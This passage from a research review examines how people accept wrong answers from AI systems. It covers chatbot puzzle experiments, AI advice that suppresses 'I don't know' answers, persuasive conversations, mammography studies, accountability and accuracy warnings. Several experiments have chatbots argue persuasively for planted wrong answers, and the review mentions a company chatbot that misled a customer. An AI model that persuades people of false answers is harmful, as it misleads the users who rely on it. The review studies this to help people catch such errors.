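People accept many of the wrong answers chatbots give them. In one direct comparison, participants accepted a wrong answer much more often after a conversation than after a bare hint. It is less clear how much of this comes from a high opinion of chatbots.

Most of the systems described so far gave an alarm, a score or a one-word verdict. A chatbot can also give reasons, and more of them if the user objects. Its tone is a poor guide to its accuracy, because a wrong answer can sound as sure as a right one. Users also usually have beliefs about it before a study begins, because most have already used ChatGPT or something like it. People who try a simulated radar aid know only what the researchers tell them.

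### Puzzles with planted errors

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles of a type that often draws a quick wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation either way. People opened the chat for just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

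People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Both chatbot figures include puzzles for which people never opened the chat.

The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. The planted errors lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, though people opened the chat on only 52.8% of those puzzles. If an unopened chat had no effect, reading a wrong answer lowered accuracy by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528). So for every 100 wrong answers people read, they accepted about 80 but gave only about 27 fewer right answers than they would have without the chatbot.

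By the same reasoning, reading a right answer raised accuracy by about 46 points. Overall, people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, slightly more than people working alone, even though about half its answers were wrong.

With the chatbot, people's confidence rose more than their accuracy. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people without it. If we read these ratings as percentages, both groups were overconfident, by about 26 points with the chatbot and 20 without. Confidence did not fall significantly as the number of planted errors rose.

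A second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered their accuracy but did not reliably change how selectively they followed the chatbot. In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers that they read, compared with 20.0% for people without rewards or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%).

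These rates imply that sensitivity (d') rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, while the criterion (c) fell only from about 1.0 to 0.8. People became a little more suspicious, but mostly they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiment introduced the rewards and the feedback together, so it cannot show which helped.

Shaw and Nave combined all their data, from 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, and found that people accepted 73.2% of the wrong answers they read. They call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that someone adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny. But they inferred the lack of scrutiny from people's answers, so someone who worked through a puzzle, reached the common wrong answer and then saw the chatbot give the same one would also count as having surrendered.

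The term is part of a theory in which AI is a third system of thought, alongside intuition and deliberation. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw and Nave argue that AI now influences decisions as much as the other two. The experimental results can be explained without this theory. A person who has found chatbots good at puzzles has a reason to accept their answers, just as the clerk had a reason to defer to software she believed was 95% accurate.

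### Did trust cause the acceptance?

People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept the planted errors. In the first experiment, a trust score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. The experiments cannot show that trust caused people to accept the errors, although Dolan (2026) presents the link as causal in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*.

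Shaw and Nave measured trust with a three-item questionnaire after the puzzles, so, as with Skitka's students, the errors people caught may have shaped their opinion of the system. People who find such puzzles hard might also both trust AI more and miss more errors, although trust was only weakly correlated with Shaw and Nave's other trait measures, including scores on a short intelligence test.

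Most experiments with chatbots measure users' trust or leave it out, but do not randomly vary it. They are therefore better evidence that people accept wrong answers than that belief in the chatbot causes them to.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Declining to answer is often the safest response to a question people can't judge, but Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people would do so. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. They chose details that online text seldom mentions, so their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered incorrectly.

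In the second experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for people who could ask the AI. Both figures count blanks and nonsense as well as "I don't know". Across the groups that earned nothing for accuracy, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. People with access to the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so it did more than fill gaps in their knowledge. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

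In the last three experiments, some people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined to answer. The table shows how this changed their answers.

| Experiment | Access to AI | Declined, unpaid | Declined, paid | Right, unpaid | Right, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule explained once | No | 17% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| | Yes | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
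| Reminder with every question | No | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| | Yes | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| Reminders, and advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
| | Yes | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

Payment made people ask for advice less often and get more questions right, but people with AI still rarely declined to answer. In the experiment with reminders and optional advice, these rates imply an average loss of about 36 cents over six questions with AI, compared with 3 cents without it. Marcoccia and colleagues expected AI to weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline, but found no significant sign of this. Showing the advice automatically made little difference, so the effect did not depend on people choosing to ask for it.

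Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people were not delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what people knew at the time, and nobody told them that the questions were chosen to make the AI fail. Under the payment rule, answering earns money on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Someone who thought the AI was right 70% of the time would expect to gain 4 cents by copying its answer.

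The researchers did not ask people how often they expected the AI to be right, so the experiments cannot show whether people acted on a mistaken belief or would have accepted any plausible answer. They also did not test whether people would stop saying "I don't know" when the advice was usually right, as it would be with better models. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the other questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest.

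### A conversation and a bare hint

To find out whether the conversation itself matters, researchers need to compare an answer given in conversation with the same answer given without one. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did this in the third of four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They also randomly varied the assistant's track record.

The 420 students in this experiment first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. They then received advice on five of the questions. The assistant argued for the right answer on the first four for some students, and for the wrong answer on all five for others. Only some students learned the correct answer after each question. Some had a conversation with the assistant, and others saw only a line claiming that one of the answers was correct.

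The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always gave the wrong answer to it. After a conversation, 42% of students switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% after a bare hint.

| Assistant's first four answers | Feedback? | Accepted the wrong answer after a conversation | Accepted it after a bare hint |
|---|---|---|---|
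| All right | Yes | 67% | 25% |
| All wrong | Yes | 21% | 6% |
| All right | No | 38% | 19% |
| All wrong | No | 48% | 16% |

The comparison is imperfect because the researchers introduced the hint as coming from "an experimental AI assistant" but called the conversation partner "an advisor". The word "experimental" may have made the hint's source seem less capable, as the description of an untested prototype did in Mayer's experiments.

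Conversation made students more likely to accept wrong answers, but it also helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. On the first four questions, without feedback, students who disagreed with the conversational assistant switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. With bare hints, they switched 25% and 32% of the time.

Some wrong answers are hard to defend at length. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The correct answer is day 9. When the model had to argue for day 5, it abandoned that answer in 54% of conversations.

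People need some knowledge of their own to benefit from this. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that arguing for the truth made the AI about 17 percentage points more persuasive when people had been 90% confident in their first answer, but only about one point more when they had been 50% confident. People often ask chatbots about things they don't know, and those may be the questions where reading an argument helps them least to catch errors.

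Comparing assistants with different track records gives better evidence about the effect of belief than a trust questionnaire does, because students were randomly assigned to an assistant. Among students who received feedback, those whose assistant had always been right caught 33% of the final errors, compared with 79% of those whose assistant had always been wrong. So what students learned about the assistant affected whether they rejected its next wrong answer. But the contrast was extreme, and someone who knows that an assistant has been wrong four times out of four can reject its fifth answer without examining it.

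Without feedback, the two groups did not clearly differ. Only 97 students had conversations without feedback, so the ten-point gap in the table could easily be chance. Resisting some of the earlier wrong answers did not make students noticeably more suspicious of the assistant later. In much real work, including reviews of AI safety outputs, nobody supplies the correct answer straight away.

An earlier experiment used questions that people felt unsure about. With feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded people 61% of the time, though they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7.

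The students seem to have relied on the AI from the start. In the fourth experiment, with people recruited online, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it on the first question, compared with 50% for human advisers. Nobody told participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with the AI guessed correctly. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', who were other participants and often knew little about the question. Better arguments could therefore explain the AI's advantage just as well as participants' belief in AI could.

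The researchers also told the chatbots to defend their assigned answers as persuasively as possible, whereas in ordinary use a chatbot that makes a mistake may correct it when a user objects. The researchers did not pay participants for accuracy.

### Confident and hedged wording

A chatbot's tone can also act as a claim about how good its answer is, like the stated confidence in the 1994 experiment on automated diagnoses. The claim is often a phrase such as "undoubtedly" or "I'm not sure" instead of a number.

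In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people each judge 12 factual claims and 12 opinions, read an AI's response to each one, and judge it again. The researchers had prepared hedged, neutral and highly confident versions of each response, with either a little or a lot of supporting detail.

Detailed responses in a neutral tone produced the largest changes in belief overall. Highly confident responses also moved people's beliefs towards the AI's position, but were less effective at getting people to change sides. So sounding more certain does not always make a chatbot more persuasive. When the AI hedged, people were more likely to move away from its position.

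The AI was always right about the factual claims, so the experiment could not measure missed errors. After reading its responses, people judged 80.0% of the claims correctly, up from 63.3%. Anyone who moved away from a hedged factual response moved away from the truth. Some people also misunderstood which position the AI took, so a vague answer may fail for reasons unrelated to trust.

Earlier experiments did include wrong answers. Wu and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on incorrect answers. They also report that Zhou and colleagues found the same year that people were more likely to look up an answer themselves when the AI expressed uncertainty. This suggests that doubtful wording can prompt people to check answers, as well as make them readier to reject them.

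Hedging is more useful when the hedges fall on wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and hedges on 20. A user checks only the hedged answers and catches every error among them. If the hedges fall at random, the user will catch about two errors. If eight of the ten wrong answers are hedged, the user will catch eight with the same number of checks. Random hedging could do harm if users assume that answers without hedges are correct.

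*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues that supports this. People in the study were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a model's wording matched its actual confidence. Such wording could make users' trust more specific, as Lee and See recommend.

### When an organisation stands behind the chatbot

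A customer who asks an airline's chatbot about a refund has another reason to believe it, because the answer comes from the company that sets the rules. The customer is also trying to sort out a refund rather than testing the chatbot. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed research on such chatbots and on the plausible but false answers known as hallucinations.

The review distinguishes between suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and letting it affect a decision, which researchers often treat as the same. All 18 studies in its main table examined whether answers affected decisions, but only six examined checking and two examined suspicion. So when people rely on an AI less, it is often unclear whether they found the error or just became wary of the AI. Most of the studies also used general chatbots or simulated advisers, because direct research on chatbots that speak for an organisation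 is rare.

Blanchard and colleagues argue that marketing may undo the effect of a company's own warnings. A company may warn customers that its chatbot can make mistakes while also advertising it as reliable. Such warnings have had weak and mixed effects. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, with a $193,000 penalty, for claiming without evidence that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer. The case shows that companies make such claims, but not how much the claims affect whether users check a chatbot's answers.

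In a 2024 Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot. The correct information was elsewhere on the same site, but a customer would have had to doubt the chatbot's answer before thinking to check it.

People using a fluent chatbot can also fail to reach answers that it gets right on its own. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Bean and colleagues, in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The AI models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their ordinary sources of information.

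An organisation's name might make people check less or suspect a sales pitch. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that researchers don't yet know whether people scrutinise these chatbots less than ordinary search or other sources of information.

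## Do expertise and incentives protect people?

Experts tend to catch more of an AI's errors than novices do, but they still miss many. Holding people accountable for the result has had mixed effects. It reduced errors among students but had no clear effect on pilots, and a written record of the AI's advice seems to have made radiologists follow it slightly more. Most participants in the chatbot experiments had no special knowledge of the questions and little to lose by getting them wrong.

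### Radiologists and a purported AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI system. The researchers had actually chosen the suggestions themselves. The radiologists gave each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The suggested category was right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

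| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years on the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). When the AI's advice was wrong, they chose the right category more than twice as often as the inexperienced group. They accepted just as much of the right advice, so they were better at telling good advice from bad rather than only more suspicious of the AI. But the group had only five members, who made 60 ratings with wrong advice.

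The table does not show how much harm the wrong advice did, because nobody rated the mammograms without advice. Some of the 12 mammograms with wrong advice may have been hard to classify anyway. Radiologists could also reject the AI's category and pick a different wrong one, so the inexperienced group did not necessarily follow the wrong advice the other 80% of the time.

The experiment was also a simulation. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the advice was wrong far more often than advice from systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment therefore shows that wrong advice can mislead even experienced radiologists, but not how often it does so in a clinic. The true rate could be higher, since people tend to miss rare errors, or lower, since radiologists may take more care over real patients. A real AI would also make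 its errors on particular kinds of image, and radiologists might find those errors easier or harder to question than ones researchers had planted.

The system's first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. But no group began with a worse record, so the experiment can't show whether the good start made them miss more errors. They also may not have been deferring to AI in particular. Sánchez cites another experiment in which wrong advice harmed physicians' diagnoses by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

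### A real AI that missed cancers

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) measured how well people read mammograms with and without a commercial AI. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided. Six weeks later, they read the same cases with the AI, which marked suspicious areas and scored each one out of 100.

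The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The readers detected a median of 71% of these without the AI but only 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) with the AI, 0.44 per second compared with 0.47 without it. That drop seems small compared with the drop in detection, so some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

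Another 14 cases were healthy, but the AI had marked something in them. Readers still raised fewer false alarms on these with the AI than without it, correctly clearing 39% rather than 21%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI's marks had scores of 35 or lower. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when working alone, but only two did with the AI. A low score may reassure a reader who would otherwise have worried.

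So the readers became less willing to raise an alarm in both kinds of case. Everyone used the AI in the second session, so some of the change may have come from reading the cases a second time. The readers knew mammograms well but were also new to working with AI, according to Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*.

### How much does experience help?

Other studies find a smaller advantage for experts than Dratsch did. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on a 2026 study by Pesapane and colleagues, who also planted wrong advice. The least experienced radiologists followed it in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%.

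In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) compared 54 students with 40 qualified radiographers, who take X-rays and sometimes interpret them. Each person judged whether three sets of X-rays of arms and hands showed a problem, first alone and then with an AI's heatmaps and diagnosis. The AI had done well in laboratory tests, but it was right on only 12 of the 21 sets in the study. Its feedback made both groups more accurate overall, but not when the AI was wrong. It also did not make the students more accurate when the patient really had a problem.

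Both groups said they trusted the AI less by the end, although nobody told them the correct answers, so they must have become suspicious of some of its output on their own. With three sets each, though, they had little chance to act on that suspicion.

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI. AI helped experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six, and helped experts more in two. These results do not show who catches more of the AI's errors, because an AI that is usually right will help the people who know least even if they never question it.

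Only 13 of the 45 studies analysed right and wrong advice separately. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice, and one found the same for more self-confident people, which fits Lee's findings on self-confidence. Jackson and colleagues left out studies with fewer than 30 participants, a rule that would exclude the experiments by Dratsch and Taib.

### Do experts who think well of AI miss more?

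Eleven of the studies in the review measured what clinicians thought of AI, or of their own ability, before they used the system, but none tested whether those attitudes affected how well the clinicians performed. In two studies, clinicians with negative attitudes agreed with the AI less often. That could mean they caught more of its errors, rejected more of its good advice, or both.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), an experiment published after the review's search, comes closer to an answer. In it, 105 doctors imagined treating a fictional rare disease with a fictional new drug. An AI had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and another 30 as less sensitive. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether that patient recovered.

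The AI's labels did not predict how well the drug worked. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors still gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50.

The doctors' own treatment choices made the labels look more accurate than they were. At those treatment rates, a typical doctor would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, compared with about 14 of the others, only because more of the first group got the drug. To notice the error, the doctor had to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other. About 70% of them recovered in each group.

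In a second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others, when the correct rating was zero. They had good evidence that the drug didn't work, because a typical doctor left about 19 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover.

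Vinas and colleagues conclude that doctors were as easily misled as the members of the public they had tested earlier, in *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*. However, they did not test the two groups in the same experiment. The earlier experiments varied how much of the drug was available and did not present the labels as the work of an AI. Because the disease was invented, the doctors could not use their medical knowledge to check the labels. They also did not know whether anyone had tested the AI, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Trusting the labels was therefore reasonable at first but harder to justify after 60 patients.

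Knowledge of the subject isn't always enough either, since the Greek teachers only partly corrected harsh grades in their own subjects.

After the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues asked the doctors how reliable they thought the AI's classification had been, and the average rating was 3.65 out of 5. They expected doctors who gave higher ratings to follow the labels more, but found no significant link. The doctors' general attitudes towards AI made no significant difference to their decisions either.

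The lack of a link between doctors' opinions of the AI and how much they followed it counts against the idea that a higher opinion of a system leads people to miss more of its errors. Even if opinions had no effect on behaviour, doctors who noticed that the labels were wrong should have rated the AI lower and followed it less, which would have produced a link. But a single five-point question is a crude measure, and a sample of this size could miss a modest effect. The experiment also measured opinions instead of varying them, so it is weaker evidence about cause than Bowden's air traffic experiment.

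### Training in the use of AI

Expertise in AI might help where medical expertise doesn't. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a study of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

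Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

These averages include three cases in which both groups received unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the gap may have been larger among those who read its recommendations.

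The course did not fully protect the physicians from wrong advice. It may still have helped, but we can't tell because, as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group without AI, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of right advice.

Jackson and colleagues found little sign that knowing about AI improves clinicians' decisions. The few studies that examined this found either no effect on performance or a harmful one.

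### Being answerable for the result

In RSNA's account of the mammogram study, Dratsch suggested that automation bias might decrease if users felt accountable for their own decisions. The clerk's calculation supports this, because checking is worth more to her when an uncaught error has worse consequences for her.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias among students in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. This shows that people can reduce such errors when they have a reason to, at least in a short laboratory task.

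The result did not carry over clearly to professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights, and varied how accountable the pilots were for their actions, which made no significant difference to their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors.

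One explanation is that pilots already take responsibility for their flights, so an experimenter's instructions add little. Another is that careful pilots both feel more responsible and check more, without the feeling causing the checking. The researchers found the link between feeling responsible and checking only when they looked back through the data, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment with students.

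Money can help too, at least when people also learn whether they were right, as in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment.

### When a record encourages deference

Accountability can also make people more likely to follow an AI. Bernstein and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They worked alone in the first session. In the other three, they saw results that supposedly came from an AI, 12 of which the researchers had made wrong (eight false alarms and four misses). The radiologists believed that the AI's results would be deleted in one of these sessions and kept on file in the other two. The table leaves out one of the "on file" sessions, in which the AI also drew a box around the suspicious area.

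| | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless follow-up after a false alarm | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| No follow-up after a miss | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

For false alarms, the difference between keeping and deleting the AI's results was statistically significant (p = 0.03). But with six radiologists and eight X-rays, it amounts to about three decisions out of 48. The AI's wrong results did far more harm than keeping a record of them did.

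The effect makes sense if the radiologists worried about having to defend their decisions. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance that a patient needs a follow-up scan, and that missing a problem is three times as bad as ordering a needless scan. She should order the scan only if the chance is above 25%, so she doesn't. If the file will show that she ignored an AI's warning, missing a problem might be twice as bad for her as before. The threshold then drops to about 14%, so she orders the scan, even though her opinion of the AI hasn't changed.

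The law may add to this pressure. Sánchez notes that clinicians may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation, and for ignoring available information if they reject a correct one. Little is known about how these risks affect everyday work, since only two of the 45 studies in Jackson's review took place in real clinical settings.

### The size of each protection

Among professionals, the best evidence of protection is for long experience with the same kind of case, but the largest benefit was measured in five radiologists. The clearest effects of incentives were found in students and members of the public.

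| Possible protection | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long experience (Dratsch) | Radiologists reading mammograms | Correct despite wrong advice: 45.5%, compared with 19.8% for the inexperienced |
| Long experience (Pesapane) | Radiologists | Followed wrong advice: 30.0%, compared with 41.7% for the least experienced |
| Medical training (Vinas) | Doctors treating an invented disease | No clear advantage over the public, who took part in separate experiments |
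| A 20-hour AI course (Qazi) | Physicians in Pakistan | Benefit unknown; wrong advice still lowered scores by 14 points |
| Accountability for accuracy or overall performance (Skitka) | Students | Fewer errors of omission and commission |
| Accountability set by researchers (Mosier) | Pilots | No significant effect |
| Rewards and feedback together (Shaw and Nave) | Members of the public solving puzzles | Rejected 42.3% of wrong answers, compared with 20.0% |
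| Deleting the AI's result (Bernstein) | Six radiologists | Needless follow-ups after false alarms: 80.5%, compared with 86.0% |

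## What should users be told about a system's accuracy?

Telling people where a system tends to go wrong is probably more useful than telling them how accurate it is overall. In experiments, overall accuracy figures and general warnings have only sometimes helped people catch errors, and they still missed many. A disclosure that only makes people more suspicious may lead them to reject more correct outputs without getting better at spotting wrong ones.

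### "20% wrong" and "80% correct"

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested honest statements about an AI in an invented medical task. People classified pictures of tissue as positive or negative for a disease, depending on whether most of the cells were dark or light. Each of the first 60 pictures came with a recommendation, supposedly from an AI. The recommendation was wrong for ten pictures, all with the same mix of cells. People then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

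The first experiment had 175 students. Some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest saw no figure. The researchers had rounded the true error rate, 16.7%, up to 20%.

| | "20% wrong" | "80% correct" | No figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on the ten pictures with wrong advice | 13% | 20% | 29% |
| Errors on the same kind of picture with the AI off | 7% | 13% | 19% |
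| Students' estimate of the AI's error rate | 27.3% | 35.0% | 22.3% |

The statistical tests do not support Vicente and Matute's conclusion that emphasising the risk of error protects people more than emphasising accuracy does, although the averages are consistent with it. In pairwise comparisons, the only significant difference was between the group told "20% wrong" and the group given no figure, and only for the last five of the ten misleading pictures. On those five, the two wordings did not differ significantly (p = 0.997). Which colour meant "positive" also affected how many errors people made. After the researchers allowed for this, the difference between the three groups across all ten pictures was no longer significant (p = 0.07).

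The figures did no visible harm, because all three groups did about equally well when the AI was right.

Earlier research on how to word an accuracy figure is mixed. Vicente and Matute describe a 2005 study by Lacson and colleagues in which people used an automated aid to spot a particular letter among others. People used the aid differently when they read that it was 80% correct than when they read that it was 20% incorrect. Kim and Song later compared the same two wordings in a desert survival exercise and found no difference. In their study, either figure made people trust the AI less and accept fewer of its recommendations than no figure did.

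That last result is the opposite of Lai and Tan's, whose participants followed a model more when they saw an accuracy figure. The effect may depend on what people would have assumed about the system without the figure.

### General warnings

A warning doesn't have to include an accuracy figure. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, 198 people recruited online read that AI recommendations can help to reduce human error. About half of them also read that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased or wrong. When the AI's advice about a picture was wrong, people who had read the warning made errors about 17% of the time, compared with 30% for the others.

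The third experiment tested the same warning with 243 people, and this time it made little difference. People with the AI made errors on 32% of the misleading pictures if they had read the warning and 35% if they had not, a difference that was not significant. People who worked without the AI made errors on only 4% of the same pictures, so the AI's bad advice added about 28 percentage points of error with the warning and 31 without it.

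Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still protected people after the AI was switched off. Error rates were then 15% for people who had read the warning, 24% for those who had used the AI without the warning, and 6% for those who had never had the AI. The warned group did not differ significantly from the group that never had the AI, while the unwarned group did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not establish that the warning helped.

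Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tried a stronger instruction. Their 131 participants either sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out or judged whether images were real photographs. They did the task alone, then again on another day with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice's accuracy started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then returned to 90%. Everyone read that the AI was very good at the task but might make some errors. For 61 of them, the instructions added that its errors could be obvious to humans and that participants should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

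People given this extra instruction accepted 44.2% of the wrong advice and 85.1% of the right advice, while the others accepted 46.0% and 85.9%. These rates imply a sensitivity (d') of about 1.2 in both groups, so the instruction did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. Peters and Scharlau write in their abstract that the instruction made performance worse, but in their discussion they describe no change, with a small tendency towards worse performance, which fits the figures better. Only one of their four sub-experiments favoured the instruction.

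Both groups knew that the AI could make errors, so the comparison shows only that a strong warning added little to a mild one. Participants may also have been unable to act on the strong warning, since being told to look for errors helps little if they can't recognise them. Their sensitivity without advice averaged 0.95, which corresponds to getting about two thirds of items right. Vicente and Matute's task was much easier, which may be why their warning worked at least once.

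The timing of a disclaimer might matter too. Peters and Scharlau point to a 2024 study by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen throughout reduced over-reliance on a language model. In another 2024 study, by Metzger and colleagues, a disclaimer shown only beforehand did not change people's attitudes to the model's output.

Warnings can also put people off a good system. Vicente and Matute describe an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust a fair model if it came with a warning about bias.

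### When a figure differs from what people expect

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested whether an accuracy figure helps people avoid bad advice. 545 people in the United States read transcripts of a 1950s television game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Participants guessed which contestant was honest in each of five transcripts, then saw an AI's picks and could switch to them. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five, and about half the participants knew how many.

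| AI's accuracy | Switched to AI's pick, no figure | Switched, with figure | Final accuracy, no figure | Final accuracy, with figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

When people weren't given an accuracy figure, they expected the AI to be right about 60% of the time, whichever version they had. Learning that it was only 20% or 40% accurate made them switch less. Learning that it was 60% accurate made no significant difference, presumably because they already believed it.

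Switching less did not always make people more accurate. With the 20% AI, the groups with and without the figure ended with almost the same accuracy. Bhattacharya and colleagues argue that the figure still helped, because people without it ended five percentage points less accurate than their own first picks, while people with it did not become less accurate. But the group without the figure had started higher, at about 31% compared with 25%, so some of that drop may be chance. With the 40% AI, people who saw the figure ended significantly more accurate than people who did not.

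The AI with 20% accuracy was worse than picking a contestant at random, yet people who knew its accuracy still switched to its pick in 14% of cases. The figure they had was unusually informative because it described the same five picks they saw. Accuracy figures usually come from tests on other cases, which may be easier or harder than the user's own.

An AI that was better than people expected had even less effect in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026). In the study, 377 people each looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the chance that the person was over 21. They then saw an AI's verdict on whether the person was more likely to be over or under 21, and could revise their estimate. About half the participants learned that the AI was right about 76% of the time and did better than most humans. With each verdict, they also saw how often the AI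 was right about people over 21 (83%) and under 21 (70%).

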